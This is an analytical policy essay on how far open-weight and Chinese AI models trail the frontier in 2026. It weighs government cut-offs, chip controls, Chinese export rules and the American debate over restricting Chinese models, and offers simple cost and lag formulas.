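The open-weight lag is how far the best open-weight models trail the frontier, wherever their developers are based. The Chinese lag compares the best Chinese models with the best American ones, whether or not people can download them. The two lags are easy to confuse because the strongest open-weight model is Chinese and the strongest closed models are American. Comparing Kimi K3.1 Pro with the Claude models therefore gives both lags, which were 93 days on 3 December 2026.

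A single company could separate the open-weight lag from the Chinese lag by changing its release policy. If Anthropic published the weights of Claude Fable 5.2, the open-weight lag would fall to zero, but the Chinese lag would still be about three months. If Moonshot had kept Kimi K3.1 Pro closed, the Chinese lag would be the same, but the open-weight lag could have been as long as the 177 days of Amazon's Ergo. Raschka puts the leading American and Chinese open-weight models about three months apart. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max is closed, so it can affect only the Chinese lag.

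Someone choosing a model to download or defending a network against criminals needs to know the open-weight lag, but a comparison of two armies depends on the Chinese lag. In a July post for Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he mainly fears an authoritarian state building stronger AI than the United States has, and that open weights are irrelevant to that fear. The most dangerous model might be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese military, and no public index would include it.

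Threats also concern the future, so their force depends on how long the other side would have to wait for a comparable model. In July scaling01 put Kimi K3 about five months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but expected Chinese models to need eleven months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. The wait may have been shorter, since in November Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Claude Fable 5 on a different index, and Fable 5 is roughly as capable as Mythos Preview on the ECI.

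### Cutting off closed models

The American government used this lever on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5. It ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but it considered the bypass minor.

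The Commerce Department withdrew the order after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available to everyone again on 1 July. Only approved American government bodies and members of Project Glasswing regained access to Mythos 5, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

During those 18 days, customers could still use Claude Opus 4.8, which was weaker than Fable 5 but only 12 days older. On 4 November, 145 days after the order, Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had a higher general score than Fable 5. People abroad could have downloaded it even if the order had still been in force. But by then Anthropic had released Fable 5.1, which the government could have withheld as well. A lasting cut-off therefore leaves a country with AI that trails the frontier by about the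 open-weight lag.

A government deciding whether to give in to such a threat can compare the demand with the cost of being cut off, which is roughly

cost = *gLT* + *S*

Here *L* is the lag in months, *g* is what each month of progress is worth to the country per month, *T* is how many months the cut-off lasts, and *S* is the one-off cost of moving to other models. Suppose, using invented figures, that *g* is $50 million, *S* is $400 million and the cut-off lasts six months. The country then loses $1.0 billion with a two-month lag, $1.9 billion with a five-month lag and $5.8 billion with an 18-month lag. A shorter lag weakens the threat but doesn't remove it, because the country still has to pay *S*, which is likely to be high when the cut-off comes without notice, as it did in June.

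A state that threatens to cut off access to its models also harms itself. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes panic among foreign politicians, some of whom had long feared that Washington had a "kill switch" for American AI. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* argues that the embargo treated allies as adversaries, even though the government planned to build a lasting alliance around American AI. More than 100 American and allied security experts asked the government to lift the embargo.

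Governments that fear another cut-off have a reason to move some of their work to open-weight models, even if those models are worse. Doing so lowers *S* and weakens the next threat.

### Restricting chips

Chip controls directly affect how far Chinese models trail the frontier. They affect the open-weight lag only because so many open-weight developers are Chinese. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

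The formula *L* = log *r* / log *g*, where *g* is the yearly growth in effective compute, gives a rough estimate of the lag that ratio should produce. If effective compute grows 50-fold a year, a sevenfold advantage should produce a lag of six months. If it grows tenfold, the lag should be ten months. Epoch AI found an average Chinese lag of seven months since 2023, scaling01's estimates from the ECI in July 2026 were four to six months, and Raschka's figure for December is three. These estimates come from different indexes, so they don't prove that the lag has shrunk, but they give no sign that China's chip shortage has widened it.

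National shares are a crude measure because several American developers split US capacity and use much of it to serve customers. Chinese developers may also have more than their official share. TechCentral.ie's *US v China* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, suggested that Moonshot had evaded the chip controls, and that the Commerce Department was investigating.

A steady lag also doesn't show that the controls failed, because the lag might have been shorter without them. Amodei thinks China cannot overtake the United States without American chips, and that distillation is why Chinese models are only a few months behind. On this view, the controls have lengthened the lag about as much as distillation has shortened it. But his company competes with the Chinese developers, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls.

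Chip controls also take effect more slowly than a cut-off, because the chips a country already has keep working. And they do not affect some Chinese advantages. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that the controls are poorly suited to stopping China from collecting data as its factories use AI, especially since open models reduce the computing this requires.

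Even if the Chinese lag fell to zero, more and newer chips would let the United States run more copies of an equally good model and run them faster, as scaling01 points out.

### Supplying open models, then stopping

Users lose a closed model as soon as a government cuts it off, but if a government stops the publication of weights, they keep the models they already have, which gradually become outdated. Someone relying on Kimi K3.1 Pro in early December was three months behind the public frontier. After a year with no replacement, they would be fifteen months behind, and at the current pace the best closed models could handle tasks about 18 times as long as their model could.

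Other suppliers limit the damage China could do by withholding its models. Closed models reached Ergo's score 84 days before they reached Kimi's. If all Chinese releases stopped and American open-weight developers kept pace with the frontier, the American models would match Kimi K3.1 Pro around late February 2027. After that, users of open-weight models would be about six months behind the frontier instead of three. China could therefore add about three months to the lag by stopping its releases, equivalent to a factor of 1.7 in task length.

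The real cost would probably be higher. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August were open-weight, and that Chinese developers had built seven of those eight, so many users would have to switch. American developers also learn from Chinese models, and might slow down without new ones.

Some American politicians think China is creating this dependence on purpose. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint report comparing Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove. The committees cite researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe a strategy of cheap exports followed by "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". They also note that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

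The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. The committees are right that a renamed and modified model is harder to trace than a radio on a mast. But a Chinese developer cannot switch off a copy on someone else's server, so users depend on China mainly for the next version. Removing Huawei's equipment also took years, while replacing a model takes months at most by the committees' own account.

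### Is Beijing preparing to limit releases?

There are signs that Beijing wants the power to limit foreign access to China's most advanced models. In July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss such limits. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) suggests that Chinese officials had seen the American government control the release of models like Mythos and wanted a similar power.

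On 16 October two Chinese ministries published a draft export control list that adds 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, and from AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

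The draft restricts ordinary releases much less. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports that open-source releases would get licences automatically, and that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered to release models openly and license them abroad. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model so far, a week after the draft appeared and published the weights twelve days later.

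*No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a column in The Straits Times, concludes that Beijing is not stopping the flow of open models but "is making clear that it can". That seems right, because an automatic licence restricts nobody but creates a step at which officials could later refuse approval.

The draft also exempts foreign use of Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. If Chinese developers kept their best models closed and sold access, the Chinese government would gain the kind of leverage that the American government used in June, and foreign users could lose access to a Chinese model overnight.

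### The American debate of 2026

American officials had considered restricting Chinese models before Kimi K3 appeared. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four earlier proposals:

- The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, which Axios' source said would effectively cut off American access without a licence.
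- The National Security Agency and the White House's cyber office considered an official warning about Chinese developers.
- The White House considered an order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
- Commerce circulated draft rules that would have used its powers over supply chains against Chinese open-source models.

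Officials who feared that regulation would hold back innovation stopped all four. By July 2026 some of those officials had left, and Kimi K3 revived the idea. Axios wrote that the comfortable lag in earlier estimates, such as CAISI's eight months for DeepSeek, might have collapsed.

People worried about security took the short lag to mean that dangerous abilities were close, while opponents of a ban took it to mean that a ban would deprive American companies of cheaper models almost as good as the best ones. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, said in June that the American lead was only six to nine months, and in July he accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors.

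Both sides' cases depended on more than general ability. On 23 July the British and American testing institutes reported that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models at hacking, which weakened the argument that this particular model was an emergency.

The White House then moved its complaint from open weights to distillation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Kratsios defended open models but accused Moonshot of covertly copying Anthropic's Fable, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations.

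On 24 July companies including Nvidia, Meta, Google, Amazon and OpenAI signed an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The letter does not mention China. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, points out that opponents of restrictions had business reasons. For example, Nvidia sells chips to everyone running open models, and companies that build on other developers' models want cheap ones.

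Anthropic did not sign the letter. Amodei wrote three days later that the company had never asked for a ban, and that banning use by American businesses would not stop criminals. He called instead for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models. He disagreed with the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers.

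The debate ended without a ban. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that in August the administration completed a voluntary scheme for reviewing models before release, which explicitly does not restrict open models afterward. By mid-October the administration had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). Z.ai was already on the list for other reasons, but American researchers could still download and use its GLM-5.3, so a listing alone evidently does not keep a model out of the country.

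Officials have since turned to milder measures. ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports a plan to make companies such as Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen, disclose their use of Chinese AI on their websites. It was unclear in November whether the plan had much support.

The House committees want Washington to go further and build an American alternative. They argue that people can no longer assume Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in critical areas, particularly hacking. GLM-5.3's performance supports their argument on writing exploits, but not on Epoch AI's broader hacking index, which still showed a lag of six to seven months in October.

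### Would a ban by one country work?

Lambert bets that bans will prove unworkable, assuming that another state would eventually train and publish whatever the United States had banned. In Interconnects he adds that such models would still reach the American market, with less oversight than before.

The best reply is that, even so, it matters how long "eventually" is. If the United States and China both limited releases, the remaining countries that could supply open models would have only 18% of the world's computing capacity. By the earlier formula, a country with 1% of the world's capacity would trail the United States by 13 months if effective compute grows 50-fold a year, and by 22 months if it grows tenfold. An agreement between the two governments could therefore greatly lengthen the lag and give defenders much more time. The estimate is rough, because copying would shorten the lag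 and one developer can seldom use all of a country's capacity.

Such an agreement looks unlikely soon, because China would give up influence abroad and much of the American industry opposes restrictions. Amodei, who wants testing before release rather than a ban, also says testing would have to include China to be effective. He thinks the Chinese government might agree to some cooperation on biological weapons because China would benefit too.

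Lambert's argument also doesn't apply to rules with a narrower aim. A government can keep Chinese models out of its own offices through its purchasing rules, regardless of who else publishes or uses those models. In December 2026, an American agency that required open weights would give up about three months of progress by choosing Ergo over Kimi K3.1 Pro. In July, before Amazon released Ergo, its options would have been worse.

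### Three kinds of state

The table assumes that the best open-weight models remain Chinese and the best closed ones American, so that both lags change together:

| Case | United States | China | Country with no frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near parity (under 3 months) | A cut-off costs others little beyond the disruption | Can offer a nearly full substitute for American models | Can refuse most American demands if it has the hardware |
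| Short lag (3 to 9 months) | Can withhold the newest abilities for some months | Can offer a usable substitute and threaten to withhold the next one | Can bargain with both suppliers |
| Long lag (1 to 2 years) | Can demand a lot for access | Has less to offer abroad and more need of foreign chips | Must accept American terms or use much older models |
| Growing lag | Gains leverage every year | Has reason to bargain early, before its position weakens | Loses bargaining power every year |

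A longer lag makes US threats more powerful but also more damaging to allies, who may respond by building or buying alternatives. If open-weight models nearly match the frontier, the main remaining US advantage is its number of chips.

**China** has the most influence abroad when its models nearly match the frontier, but publishing weights is also riskiest then, because anyone who downloads them, including China's opponents, gets abilities close to the best in the world. If the Chinese government therefore limited releases, the open-weight lag would grow while the Chinese lag stayed the same. China would keep its own strength while countries without a developer lost their substitute, so the two right-hand columns of the table would no longer change together.

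For a country with no frontier developer, the open-weight lag and the number of suppliers matter more than the Chinese lag. Clark expects models like Kimi K3 to increase the "sovereign intelligence" of anyone who can run them, but most countries have few of the chips needed to do so. A country can prepare for either supplier cutting it off by keeping a copy of the newest weights, securing enough hardware to run them, and checking that its essential services work with them.
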